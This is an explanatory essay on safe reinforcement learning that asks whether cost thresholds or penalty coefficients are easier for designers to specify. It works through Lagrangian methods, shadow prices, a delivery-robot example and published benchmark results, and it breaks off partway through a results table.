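# Whether cost thresholds are easier for people to specify than penalty coefficients in safe reinforcement learning

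## The two numbers a designer can choose

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number the designer has defined to be higher when the task goes well. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximize the total reward. This total usually covers an episode, which is one attempt at the task from beginning to end, such as a game, a car trip or a working shift.

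Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that can do damage while doing a task. A robot rewarded only for speed will take shortcuts and bump into shelves and people. Forbidding every collision often doesn't work either, because a robot that never risks contact may hardly move. The designer therefore has to decide how much harm to accept in return for how much work, and give that decision to the training algorithm as a number. The number can be a limit on the harm, called a cost threshold, or the weight of a penalty for it, called a penalty coefficient. Researchers disagree about which of these people find easier to specify, and the disagreement is hard to follow without the mathematics that connects the two.

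### Reward, cost and two optimisation problems

In both approaches, the designer defines a cost, a number that records unwanted events separately from the reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. By default, its cost is 1 on every time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 on every other. For a policy π, J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode and J_c(π) is the expected total cost, where "expected" means the average over very many episodes.

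A designer who wants to charge for harm chooses a penalty coefficient λ (the Greek letter lambda) and sets the agent this problem:

maximise J_r(π) − λJ_c(π)

If λ stays the same throughout training, the method is fixed penalisation. The agent trains on a single reward, the original one minus λ times the cost, so any standard algorithm will work. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) note this advantage in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. The known drawback is that the balance between task performance and harm depends on a value someone picked by hand. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a method for training robot-control models, rejects the fixed penalty for that reason.

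A designer who wants to cap harm chooses a cost threshold d instead, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The standard model for this second problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible situations, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. A CMDP adds one or more costs, each with its own threshold. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) swaps the roles of reward and cost. It sets a minimum reward, so that the agent must succeed at the task, and minimises the cost.

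The threshold limits an average, which is easy to miss. A robot with a threshold of four collisions per shift may have nine in one shift if other shifts have few enough to keep the average at or below four. A designer who wants a guarantee for every shift has to write a different constraint.

### How an algorithm gets from a threshold to a coefficient

The usual way to solve the capped problem is to turn it into a series of charged ones. The technique, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is much older than reinforcement learning; Altman (1998) worked out conditions under which it holds for CMDPs. It replaces the capped problem with

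max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the threshold, the bracket is positive, so a larger λ makes the whole expression smaller. Since λ has no upper limit, the expression can fall without end, and such a policy can never be the best one. If a policy stays under the threshold, the bracket is negative, the minimum lies at λ = 0, and the policy keeps its full reward. The best policy is therefore the most rewarding one that respects the cap. For any particular λ, the term λd is the same for all policies, so the best policy for that λ is also the best under fixed penalisation with the same λ.

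In practice the algorithm searches for λ while the agent learns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the rule as

λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_c − d))

where K is a small step size. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. If the cost exceeds d, λ goes up and harm becomes more expensive; if the cost is below d, λ comes down, though never below zero. The agent then trains for a while on the new penalised reward, and the cycle repeats. The coefficient that the algorithm finds in this way is the Lagrange multiplier.

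*RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) applies the rule to a ride-hailing service and includes a plot that shows the typical course. The multiplier λ starts near zero, climbs as long as the policy violates the limit on poor service, and then settles in a narrow band. But Stooke and colleagues saw less stable results with the plain rule. They treat the threshold as a setpoint, like the temperature on a thermostat, and in most Safety Gym tasks costs overshot the setpoint or swung around it. Their remedy makes λ respond to the current violation and its trend as well as the accumulated total.

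An agent under a threshold d still trains on reward minus a coefficient λ times cost, but the algorithm sets λ after the designer chooses d.

### The shadow price

Let V(d) be the highest expected reward that any policy can reach with an expected cost of at most d. The graph of V(d) against d is the reward–cost frontier. It never slopes downward, because any policy allowed under a tighter cap is also allowed under a looser one. In a CMDP it is also concave, so each further unit of permitted cost adds no more reward than the unit before, and usually less.

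Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved the concavity by mixing policies. They take the best policy for a tight threshold and the best for a loose one, and average how often each takes each action in each situation. Some third policy produces exactly those averaged frequencies, and its reward and cost lie halfway between those of the first two. The frontier at the middle threshold is therefore at least as high as the average of its heights at the two original thresholds. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within the thresholds. It also requires that policies be allowed to act partly at random. The best policy under a constraint is sometimes a random mixture, as in a two-state example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020).

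Concavity is what ties the two numbers together. Suppose the designer charges λ per unit of cost. Among all policies with the same expected cost c, the charge is the same, λc, so the best of them is the one that earns V(c). The penalised problem thus shrinks to finding the c that makes V(c) − λc largest. That happens where one more unit of cost would bring in exactly as much reward as it costs, in other words where the slope of the frontier equals λ. To make the agent end up at a chosen threshold d, the coefficient has to be

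λ* = V′(d)

with V′ the slope of V. Economists call this slope the shadow price of the constraint. If the threshold rises by a small amount δ, the best attainable reward rises by about λ*δ, and that, as the textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* puts it, is what one should be prepared to pay for the increase. Where a threshold is so loose that it restricts nothing, its shadow price is zero.

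Every threshold on a concave frontier has a matching coefficient in this sense, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues construct a task in which training with a fixed coefficient does not reliably produce the required policy.

### A delivery robot

Consider a robot that delivers parcels inside a large building. The reward is the number of deliveries in a shift and the cost is the number of collisions. Suppose that the best expected number of deliveries, given c expected collisions, is

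V(c) = 20√c, up to c = 25

Beyond 25 collisions, the frontier stays flat at 100 deliveries. Below that, its slope is V′(c) = 10/√c, which gives the following values.

| Expected collisions per shift | Best expected deliveries | Shadow price (deliveries per collision) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 |
| 9 | 60 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 80 | 2.5 |
| 25 | 100 | 2 |

A manager who sets a threshold of 4 collisions gets 40 deliveries, at a shadow price of 5 deliveries per collision. Tightening the threshold to 1 halves the deliveries to 20 and doubles the shadow price to 10. The shadow price holds only for small changes. Going from 4 collisions to 5 adds about 4.7 deliveries rather than 5, because the frontier flattens as collisions increase.

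Now suppose the manager sets a coefficient instead of a threshold. With λ = 5, the robot's training score is 20√c − 5c. At one collision the score is 20 − 5 = 15, at four it is 40 − 20 = 20, and at nine it is 60 − 45 = 15 again. The score peaks at four collisions, the same number that results from a threshold of 4. In general, a coefficient of 2 or more leads to 100/λ² collisions.

A coefficient below 2 has no effect on how the robot drives. With λ = 1, 25 collisions give a score of 100 − 25 = 75 and 16 collisions give 80 − 16 = 64, so the robot does best by driving as it would with no penalty. Even the least profitable collision brings in two deliveries, which outweighs a penalty of one. A manager who tried 0.5, then 1, then 1.5 would see no change and might well conclude that penalties do not work.

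The Lagrangian rule finds the coefficient of 5 without anyone having to know the formula for the frontier. In this example, d = 4, K = 0.1 and λ starts at 0, and we assume the robot retrains fully after each change in λ. It begins with 25 collisions, 21 too many, so λ rises to 2.1. That reduces the collisions to about 22.7, and λ rises to about 4.0. The robot then has 6.4 collisions, and λ rises to 4.2. After that, λ approaches 5 in ever smaller steps as the collisions approach 4.

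### Units

The threshold d is measured in cost per episode, here collisions per shift. The coefficient λ is measured in reward per unit of cost, here deliveries per collision. This difference matters because each number depends on conventions that don't affect the other.

Suppose the company now measures reward in money and credits the robot with three euros per delivery. A threshold of 4 collisions still means what it did, but the coefficient that leads to 4 collisions is now 15 euros per collision. Someone who kept the old value of 5 would be charging less than two deliveries per collision, and the robot would go back to 25 collisions. Stooke and colleagues point out more generally that if all rewards grow by some factor, the best policy under the threshold stays the same and the multiplier grows by that factor. They also multiplied the rewards in one Safety Gym task by 0.1, 1 and 10 while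 keeping the cost limit at 25. Without a correction for scale, the multiplier had to settle at very different values, and the course of learning differed drastically between the three runs.

This is why coefficients from different tasks are hard to compare. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one rule to select fixed coefficients for five simulated tasks. Among the values tried, it picks the one with the fewest violations whose reward is not clearly below that of an agent with no penalty. The selected values range from 0.3 in three of the tasks to 10 for a walking robot called Ant. In one of the three tasks, no value met the rule, and 0.3 came closest. The values 0.3 and 10 alone do not show which agent was trained more strictly.

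Thresholds depend on the units of cost in the same way. If the robot's software logs each collision as two time steps of contact, the threshold has to rise from 4 to 8, and the matching coefficient has to fall from 5 to 2.5. Doubling the length of a shift makes a cap on collisions per shift twice as strict per hour.

How easy either number is to interpret depends on the task. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the threshold is a limit on average power, a quantity an engineer can look up in a battery's specifications, while the multiplier differs across vehicles and tasks. But a multiplier can be easy to interpret too. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions from a database of linked facts under several budgets, interprets one of its multipliers as the gain in correct answers for each additional token (a small piece of text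 that a language model processes). Interpretation is harder when the reward is an artificial mixture. In Safety Gym, for instance, robots receive a large reward for reaching a goal and small ones for moving towards it, so a coefficient is measured in points of that mixture per unsafe time step.

### Four senses of "easier to specify"

People who call one of these numbers easier to specify than the other may mean at least four different things.

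People who say thresholds are easier to specify may mean that the number is easier to understand, so the person choosing it can say what it stands for. Someone can explain "four collisions per shift" or "one collision is as bad as five lost deliveries", but probably not a coefficient of 5 on a reward made of goal bonuses and movement bonuses.

Or they may mean that people can state it consistently, giving much the same answer a week later or when the question is reworded. But a study that compared only the spread of the answers would make the coefficient look steadier than it is. Suppose a manager wavers between thresholds of 1 and 4, which match coefficients of 10 and 5. The thresholds differ by a factor of four and the coefficients by only a factor of two, though the manager's indecision about the robot is the same.

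"Easier to specify" can also mean that training with the number is more likely to yield the agent the person had in mind. If the algorithm works, a threshold of 4 yields about 4 collisions by construction, but it doesn't set the number of deliveries. A coefficient of 5 yields 4 collisions only because the frontier happens to be 20√c, and a real designer wouldn't know that formula.

Finally, a threshold may be easier to check after the fact. An inspector can average the collisions in the robot's logs and compare the result with 4. The inspector could not tell from the logs that the coefficient was 5, because that requires knowing what the robot could have achieved with more or fewer collisions. But a coefficient may be easier to contest, because it states how many deliveries a collision counts for. A worker in the building can object that a collision is worse than five late parcels, whereas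 a threshold of 4 implies the same exchange rate without stating it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and people in this debate often argue about different ones. Ray and colleagues object to penalties mainly because a designer cannot check before training which coefficient will produce the desired safety. Paternain and colleagues have much the same difficulty in mind when, after showing that weights and thresholds trace out the same frontier, they call the constrained problem often considerably simpler to specify. Those who defend the coefficient as a trade-off rate are usually talking about whether people can understand it and argue over it. A manager may understand that a coefficient weighs one collision against five deliveries and still not know how many collisions the robot will have.

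## The case for thresholds: they state the wanted result

Much of the case for thresholds grew out of frustration with tuning coefficients. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a simulated humanoid robot rewarded for walking forward. Designers add a bonus for staying upright, a penalty for using energy and another for hitting the floor hard with its feet, each with its own coefficient. Every set of coefficients has a different best policy, and researchers find a satisfactory set by retraining the robot repeatedly. Tessler and colleagues call constraints "a natural and consistent approach" because they spare the designer this search. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, made the milder claim that for many applications it can be more convenient to specify a reward and some constraints than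 to shape all behaviour through the reward.

*Safety Gym* (2019), the blog post OpenAI published alongside the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, makes the case most plainly: in constrained reinforcement learning, "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs". Its example is a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer picks the fine before training and never changes it. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it.

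These papers support their case with training runs and arguments about engineering practice. None of them tested whether designers choose thresholds better than coefficients. Their descriptions of constraints as convenient or natural reflect the judgement of experienced practitioners, which deserves some weight but is not a finding about people in general. Their other claims are about algorithms and are easier to test.

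### The scale of the reward

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same argument for thresholds across deep learning, where designers face this choice whenever a neural network has to meet a requirement. They write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". It only weighs one quantity against others, which may all have different units, so a designer has no obvious value to start from. A threshold has the same units as the quantity it limits.

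The delivery robot, which needed a new coefficient when the company switched to euros, is an example. Suppose a programmer scores each delivery as 10 points instead of 1, perhaps to match other software, and leaves the coefficient at 5. The robot's training score becomes 200√c − 5c. Four collisions give 400 − 20 = 380 points, while 25 collisions give 1,000 − 125 = 875, so the robot drives as it would with no penalty.

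| Reward per delivery | Result with a coefficient of 5 | Result with a threshold of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries |
| 10 points | 25 collisions, 100 deliveries | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries |

The example slightly overstates the problem with coefficients, because a manager who had written "five deliveries per collision" instead of "5" could have multiplied by ten. The argument therefore applies mainly to coefficients written without units, and it is strongest where the reward has no natural unit, as with the humanoid's mixture of speed, balance and soft footfalls. But a threshold also remains valid after changes to the reward that unit conversion can't correct for. If the programmer adds a bonus for moving towards the destination, the agent may gain more or less reward from collisions than before. A coefficient that used to yield 4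 collisions may then yield 2 or 10, but a threshold of 4 would not need to change.

Tessler and colleagues list this among the strengths of their algorithm. They call it "reward agnostic", meaning that multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't affect it. That is true of the best policy, but the rescaled Safety Gym runs showed that it isn't true of the training that leads there. Stooke and colleagues point out that an engineer also has to rescale the multiplier's starting value and step sizes to keep the course of learning the same.

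In the delivery robot example, with a step size of 0.1 and 25 collisions, each update raises the multiplier by 2.1. If a delivery is worth 1 point, the robot starts driving more carefully once the multiplier passes 2, which takes one update. If a delivery is worth 10 points, the multiplier has to pass 20, which takes ten updates. Tessler and colleagues used a step size of 0.0000005 in their robot experiments. Someone had to choose that value, and it depends on the reward scale much as a coefficient does.

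Ramirez and colleagues have a good answer to this: the step size affects how well an algorithm solves the problem, whereas the coefficient determines which problem it solves. An engineer who picks a bad step size gets slow or unstable training and can see that the robot has missed its limit. Stooke and colleagues also removed most of the dependence on reward scale by weighting the cost according to how strongly reward and cost each push the policy to change at that moment. Learning then ran almost identically when the reward scale varied a hundredfold.

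### Knowing the coefficient before training

Ray and colleagues' main objection to penalties is that, before running the algorithm, a designer has "no invertible map" for finding the right coefficient from a desired level of safety. If the frontier is smooth and concave, the matching coefficient exists, but it is the slope of the frontier, which nobody knows until they have trained agents on the task. A manager who is certain about wanting 4 collisions can write down that threshold before any training, but still cannot work out the coefficient.

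The experiments of Tessler and colleagues show how far a coefficient can miss. They wanted six simulated robots to keep their average motor torque below 25% so that the motors would last longer. They trained each robot with several fixed coefficients, and then with an algorithm that adjusts the coefficient to meet the limit. Results for four of the robots, with torque first and reward second, were:

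| Robot | No penalty | Fixed coefficient of 0.1 | Threshold of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 25.2%, 591.6 |

The same coefficient left Swimmer above the limit, reduced Ant's reward by about a quarter and eliminated HalfCheetah's. With the threshold, five of the six robots finished within two percentage points of 25%, although three of those were slightly over.

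The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. It tested only four fixed coefficients (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100), and a finer search would probably have found better ones. The threshold also had failures. Ant ended up almost ten points below its limit, which was unnecessary. Walker2d met the limit with no penalty at all and earned more than five times as much reward, so a perfect algorithm would have left its multiplier at zero. Training with the threshold instead produced a poor robot, even though the designer had stated the wanted result correctly.

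But even a fine search over coefficients can be difficult. In one task, Achiam and colleagues found that a coefficient of 1 led to massive costs, while a coefficient of 5 produced an agent that earned no reward. Ramirez and colleagues also report a sweep of coefficients in which none hit the target.

A designer can combine the two methods by penalising only harm above the threshold, but still has to choose a coefficient. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a newer algorithm for safe reinforcement learning, explains that if the penalty grows smoothly with the excess, for instance with its square, the penalised problem generally matches the capped one only as the coefficient goes to infinity. Suppose the delivery robot loses ρ(c − 4)² points when its collisions c exceed 4, and each delivery is again worth one point. The robot settles at about 6.0 collisions with ρ = 1 and about 4.2 with ρ = 10. Raising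 ρ further brings it closer to 4, but *CSPO* notes that large coefficients can make training noisy and the agent overcautious. Still, a designer who gets ρ wrong knows what number of collisions the robot was supposed to reach.

Ray and colleagues also criticize fixed coefficients over harm during training. A robot that learns in a real building can hurt someone on its first day, and a coefficient that suits the trained robot may be wrong for one that has just started learning. Tessler and colleagues give one reason: the agent earns little reward early in training, so a large penalty can outweigh everything else, and the agent learns only to avoid the cost.

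Ray and colleagues write that formulating safety as constraints, and exploring in a way that satisfies them, resolves both problems. The algorithms don't fully prevent harm during training, however. The Lagrangian rule raises the multiplier only after it has measured a violation, so some harm comes first. Achiam and colleagues designed their 2017 algorithm to stay close to the limit at every update, but it did worse than the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. On a scale where an unconstrained agent's excess cost is 1, it finished training with an average excess of 0.59, against about 0.02 for the Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues concede that many standard algorithms have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. These shortcomings give a designer a reason to want better algorithms, but they have little bearing on whether a threshold or a penalty coefficient is easier to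 state.

### Limits in engineering practice

Thresholds also have the advantage of being familiar to engineers. Ray and colleagues describe making a system safe as keeping it away from hazards, the conditions that lead to harm, and cite NASA's safety requirements as an example of this approach. Achiam's doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), extends the point to nuclear and chemical engineering. Engineers in these fields distinguish losses, harms that have happened, from hazards, which make losses likely. They estimate risk from how severe and how frequent incidents are, and they write safety requirements that a system must meet before they regard a risk as under control. Achiam complains that most AI safety researchers hardly know these ideas, which engineers learned from decades of accidents.

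People, or the institutions they work in, may already have a limit in mind. If a standard contains one, a designer can copy it into the training problem. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) give the example of a heating system, where they find it more straightforward to require a comfortable temperature and minimise energy use than to combine both in one reward. Most people know roughly which room temperatures they find comfortable, but few could say how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth.

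But the people who set the limit in a safety standard have already judged how bad an accident would be, how often it might happen and how much effort to spend on preventing it. A designer who copies the limit relies on their judgement. For a new kind of robot in a new kind of building, there may be no standard to copy, and engineering practice then supports using a limit but doesn't help the designer choose its value.

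The form of the constraint may also not match the safety rule. Many safety rules forbid an event outright or apply to each occasion separately, while the usual constraint in a CMDP limits an average over episodes. Ray and colleagues point out that researchers have developed other kinds. A designer can cap the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some value, the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes, or the expected cost in each situation separately. These constraints are closer to real safety rules, but some require more numbers. To cap a probability, the manager of the delivery robot has to specify both how many collisions make a bad shift and how often bad shifts may occur.

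### When further safety stops mattering

Ray and colleagues make the argument that fits thresholds most closely. They hold that safety requirements generally saturate, meaning that once a requirement is satisfied, reducing the cost further makes the system no safer in any useful sense. A threshold marks the point where this happens, whereas a fixed coefficient penalizes every unit of cost equally, even below that point.

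A threshold works well for room temperature or the load on an electrical circuit, where a value inside the limit does no damage, but less well for collisions. With a threshold of 4, the delivery robot may not exceed 4 expected collisions, however many more deliveries it could make, and it will not make even one fewer delivery to reduce the expected number from 4 to 3. If the collisions are with people, the fourth does as much harm as the fifth, and few managers would want to treat them so differently.

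Ray and colleagues do not quite follow the saturation argument. When they compare two agents that both satisfy the constraint and earn the same reward, they prefer the one with the lower cost rate, which is the average cost per time step over the whole of training. They chose this measure partly because it counts all costs, including those within the limit, and they argue that a lower rate means "fewer unsafe things happened". That would hardly matter if harm below the threshold made no difference. The two positions are consistent if less harm is always welcome but, below the threshold, is not worth any loss of reward. That is a choice about values, though, and does not follow from the nature of safety.

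### New tasks

Ray and colleagues conjecture that safety requirements are easier to reuse when they are specified separately from the task. A reward for assembling one product may be of little use for assembling another, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They recommend research on agents that move to a new task while the safety requirements stay the same, because such agents may forget what they had learned about safety.

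The conjecture is plausible, but it mostly supports having separate cost functions, which both methods have. The choice between the methods depends on whether the threshold or penalty coefficient also carries over.

Thresholds have a partial advantage here. Ramirez and colleagues expect them to transfer "more naturally across architectures and tasks" than coefficients do. If the company buys a cleaning robot whose reward is the floor area it cleans, a penalty of "five deliveries per collision" no longer means anything, and the manager has to choose a new one. A threshold of 4 collisions still makes sense, but it may be too lax if the robot works at night in an empty building, where it might avoid collisions entirely.

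Researchers do not always reuse the same threshold, even within one benchmark. Ray and colleagues used a single limit throughout Safety Gym, but a year later Stooke and colleagues used a limit of 25 for a simple robot in one task and 50 to 200 for a four-legged robot in others. A threshold keeps its meaning when the task changes, but someone still has to decide whether the old value is suitable.

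### Who notices when a requirement is loosened

Ramirez and colleagues add to the earlier case mainly by arguing that thresholds make developers more accountable. A developer who relaxes a threshold has to raise a number that everyone can read as the permitted level of harm, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient looks like routine tuning. If the delivery company raises its threshold from 4 to 6.25, anyone who reads the specification can see that it now permits more collisions. Lowering the coefficient from 5 to 4 also leads to 6.25 collisions, but the change might appear in a log as one more adjustment to improve performance.

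Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that must never produce unsafe answers. With a fixed penalty, the model may produce a few to be slightly more helpful, although nobody specified that this trade was acceptable. In another of their examples, developers try to close the gap in how a classifier treats different groups, accept a small gap to gain accuracy, and then report only the accuracy. A stated limit makes these compromises harder to overlook because the finished system either meets it or does not.

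This is a claim about how organisations behave, and the examples are hypothetical. It seems right, but much of the benefit comes from stating a limit publicly, regardless of the training method. A company could train its robot with a coefficient, promise at most 4 collisions per shift, and let inspectors check the logs. A company that trains with a threshold can also loosen it quietly by changing the cost function. If the software stops counting light contacts, the threshold stays at 4 while the actual number of collisions goes up. An outsider would have to check the definition of a collision as well as the limit.

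Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may better describe a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold, since a constraint would separate acceptable from unacceptable more sharply than the situation warrants. This exception covers many cases. For example, a manager who would accept a fifth collision in return for fifty more deliveries has a soft preference, even if the company's specification is written as a requirement. Someone has to decide which kind of quantity they are dealing with before the argument for thresholds applies, and they can't derive that decision from the mathematics of constraints.

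### The objection that constraints only move the problem

Ray and colleagues discuss at length the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to do what its user intends. A reward function that looks correct may lead to behaviour nobody wanted. Constraints require the designer to write cost functions as well, and these can be just as wrong.

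Ray and colleagues reply that the techniques used to derive rewards from human data can also produce cost functions. Many researchers now use these techniques instead of writing rewards by hand, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Ray and colleagues also suggest that dividing the specification into things to do and things not to do will help, because a learning algorithm that uses the structure of a problem has fewer possibilities to search through and usually needs less data.

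The reply shows that constraints can work together with other approaches to alignment, but not that people make fewer mistakes when they write or teach cost functions than when they write rewards. The suggestion about needing less data is again a conjecture.

Eckel and colleagues describe one such mistake. Safety Gym's default cost counts unsafe time steps, so an agent that enters a forbidden zone once and stays there can have the same total as one that repeatedly touches the edge. In their illustration, two agents have similar total costs, but one spends up to eight steps in a row in the zone and the other no more than three. Eckel and colleagues consider the long stay more harmful, but a limit on the total does not distinguish the two, so the designer would have to include the difference in the cost function.

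Achiam acknowledges in his thesis that even the best constrained algorithm will not enable a question-answering system to give reliable medical advice if nobody has assembled correct medical data and ways of evaluating the answers.

Critics are right that a designer who sets a threshold must still define harm, but so must a designer who sets a penalty. Before penalizing or capping collisions, the designer has to decide what counts as a collision and whether a hard one should count for more than a light one. A mistake in that definition undermines a penalty coefficient as much as a threshold.

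## The objection that thresholds are just as arbitrary

A designer who has defined harm carefully still has to decide how much of it to allow. Critics of thresholds doubt that anyone can choose this limit less arbitrarily than a coefficient. A limit of 25 unsafe steps chosen without a reason seems no better justified than a coefficient of 5 chosen the same way. Critics can find plenty of support for this objection in published experiments, including those in Safety Gym.

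### The number 25

Ray and colleagues leave the threshold to the system's human designer rather than building one into Safety Gym. They call it "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that someone fixes before training. In their experiments they set the threshold, d, to 25 for every constrained run, and give no reason for choosing that number. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so an agent may be unsafe for an average of 2.5 per cent of the time.

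The 18 environments with constraints vary widely in how dangerous they are. Judging by the learning curves, costs reach around 60 per episode in one of the mildest tasks and close to 300 in some of the button-pressing tasks. A limit of 25 removes somewhat more than half of the harm in the first case and over nine-tenths in the second. The kind of harm varies too. Each step inside a marked danger zone costs 1, as does each step spent pushing against a fragile vase, and Ray and colleagues add all the costs into one total.

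Later researchers kept the limit of 25. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites it as the typical threshold in Safety-Gymnasium, the extended version of Safety Gym that most researchers now use. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, all with a default limit of 25. These tasks measure quite different costs. One counts steps above a speed limit, another measures how deeply a foot sinks into a danger zone, and a third measures how far a walking robot rises above an imaginary ceiling.

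On two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, the cost limit of 25 restricts nothing, because even PPO, a standard algorithm that Tomilin and colleagues trained without regard to cost, stays below it. They call any agent below the limit safe, so PPO is the highest-scoring safe method on one of these tasks. The simulated robots also have different time steps, lasting 0.008 seconds for the simplest robot and 0.05 seconds for a four-legged one. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the same limit allows the first robot 0.2 seconds of unsafe behaviour and the second 1.25 seconds.

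At least one recent benchmark uses several limits instead of a single number. In *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), simulated robot hands have to play the piano without straining their joints or drawing too much power. The limits in the main safety experiments range from 11.26 to 19.95, and each works out at either 2 or 5 per cent of the number of steps in the piece. A longer piece gets a proportionally larger allowance, which is sensible, but the percentages are still a choice.

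### Unjustified or uninterpretable

Calling a number "arbitrary" can mean either that it is unjustified, because nobody can say why it should be used instead of another, or that it is uninterpretable, because nobody can say what it stands for.

Safety Gym's cost threshold of 25 is unjustified, but it is fairly easy to interpret. It allows a robot to be somewhere it shouldn't be on one step in forty, and anyone can say whether that sounds like a lot. A penalty coefficient of 5 in a mixed reward would be just as unjustified and much harder to interpret.

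Thresholds are not always easier to interpret than coefficients. Anyone can interpret the coefficient "five deliveries per collision", whether or not the manager has a reason for choosing it. Some thresholds are harder to understand. Xu and colleagues measure violations in three ways: whether one occurs at a given step, what proportion of the monitored parts are in violation, or how far they exceed the permitted range. Under the first measure, a limit of 14.4 allows about 14 steps with a violation. Under the second, it allows about 29 steps with half of the joints out of range. Under the third, it limits the sum of relative excesses, and even a robotics engineer would struggle to say whether 14.4 is strict.

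Much of the disagreement comes from treating these complaints as one. Defenders of thresholds mostly claim that a limit is easier to interpret, and critics mostly reply that nobody has justified the limits in use. Both claims can be true, but the critics' point weakens the stronger claim that a threshold represents what the designer wants, because it is doubtful that anyone wanted exactly 25 unsafe steps.

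### Changing the units

A threshold is stated in units of cost, so it can become badly wrong if someone changes how the system counts cost and nobody updates the number. Suppose the delivery robot has a threshold of 4 collisions per eight-hour shift, and an engineer installs new software that counts time steps of contact instead, about ten per collision. The same threshold now allows about 0.4 collisions per shift, and the robot makes only 20√0.4, or about 12.6, deliveries instead of 40.

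A coefficient does even worse under this change. A penalty of 5 per contact step amounts to 50 per collision, so the robot has 100/50² = 0.04 collisions and makes 4 deliveries.

Lengthening the shift changes the robot's behavior under the threshold but not under the coefficient. Suppose the robot works for 16 hours instead of 8, and the second half is just like the first. The limit of 4 has to cover both halves, so the robot does best with 2 collisions in each, and it makes 28.3 deliveries per half instead of 40. With a coefficient of 5, each half is the same problem as before, so the robot still has 4 collisions and makes 40 deliveries per half.

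| Change | Threshold left at 4 | Coefficient left at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries |
| Software counts contact steps, ten per collision | 0.4 collisions, 12.6 deliveries | 0.04 collisions, 4 deliveries |
| Shift lasts 16 hours (results per 8 hours) | 2 collisions, 28.3 deliveries | 4 collisions, 40 deliveries |

The usual reply is that a coefficient depends on the scale of the reward as well. That is true, but a threshold on a total also depends on the period the total covers. The designer can remove that dependence by stating a rate, such as half a collision per hour. Ray and colleagues do this when they convert 25 per episode into a cost rate of 0.025 per step, and the percentages behind the *OmniPiano* limits have the same effect.

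The period is easy to get wrong because many papers define the constraint on a discounted total, in which later costs count for less. With a common discount factor of 0.99, each step counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, so an agent that is unsafe on every step of a very long episode accumulates a total of only about 100. A limit of 25 on the discounted total would allow such an agent to be unsafe a quarter of the time, ten times as often as the same limit on the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with a discount but compare undiscounted totals with the limit of 25, so a reader has to check which total the limit applies to.

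These are real problems, and they show that "4" is not a safety requirement until someone specifies what it counts and over what period. But simple arithmetic can fix them. An engineer who knows that a collision lasts ten steps can raise the limit from 4 to 40 without knowing the robot's rewards or retraining it to see what happens.

### The same limit for every task

Correct units do not settle whether a limit suits the task. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, normally use different limits for different tasks in Safety-Gymnasium: 5 for three walking and running robots, 20 for a robot that travels to goals, 35 for one that pushes a box and 40 for one that presses buttons. To check this practice, they also trained agents with a limit of 20 on every task. The results for a Lagrangian method that had access to the true costs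 were:

| Task | Usual limit | Reward at the usual limit | Reward at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

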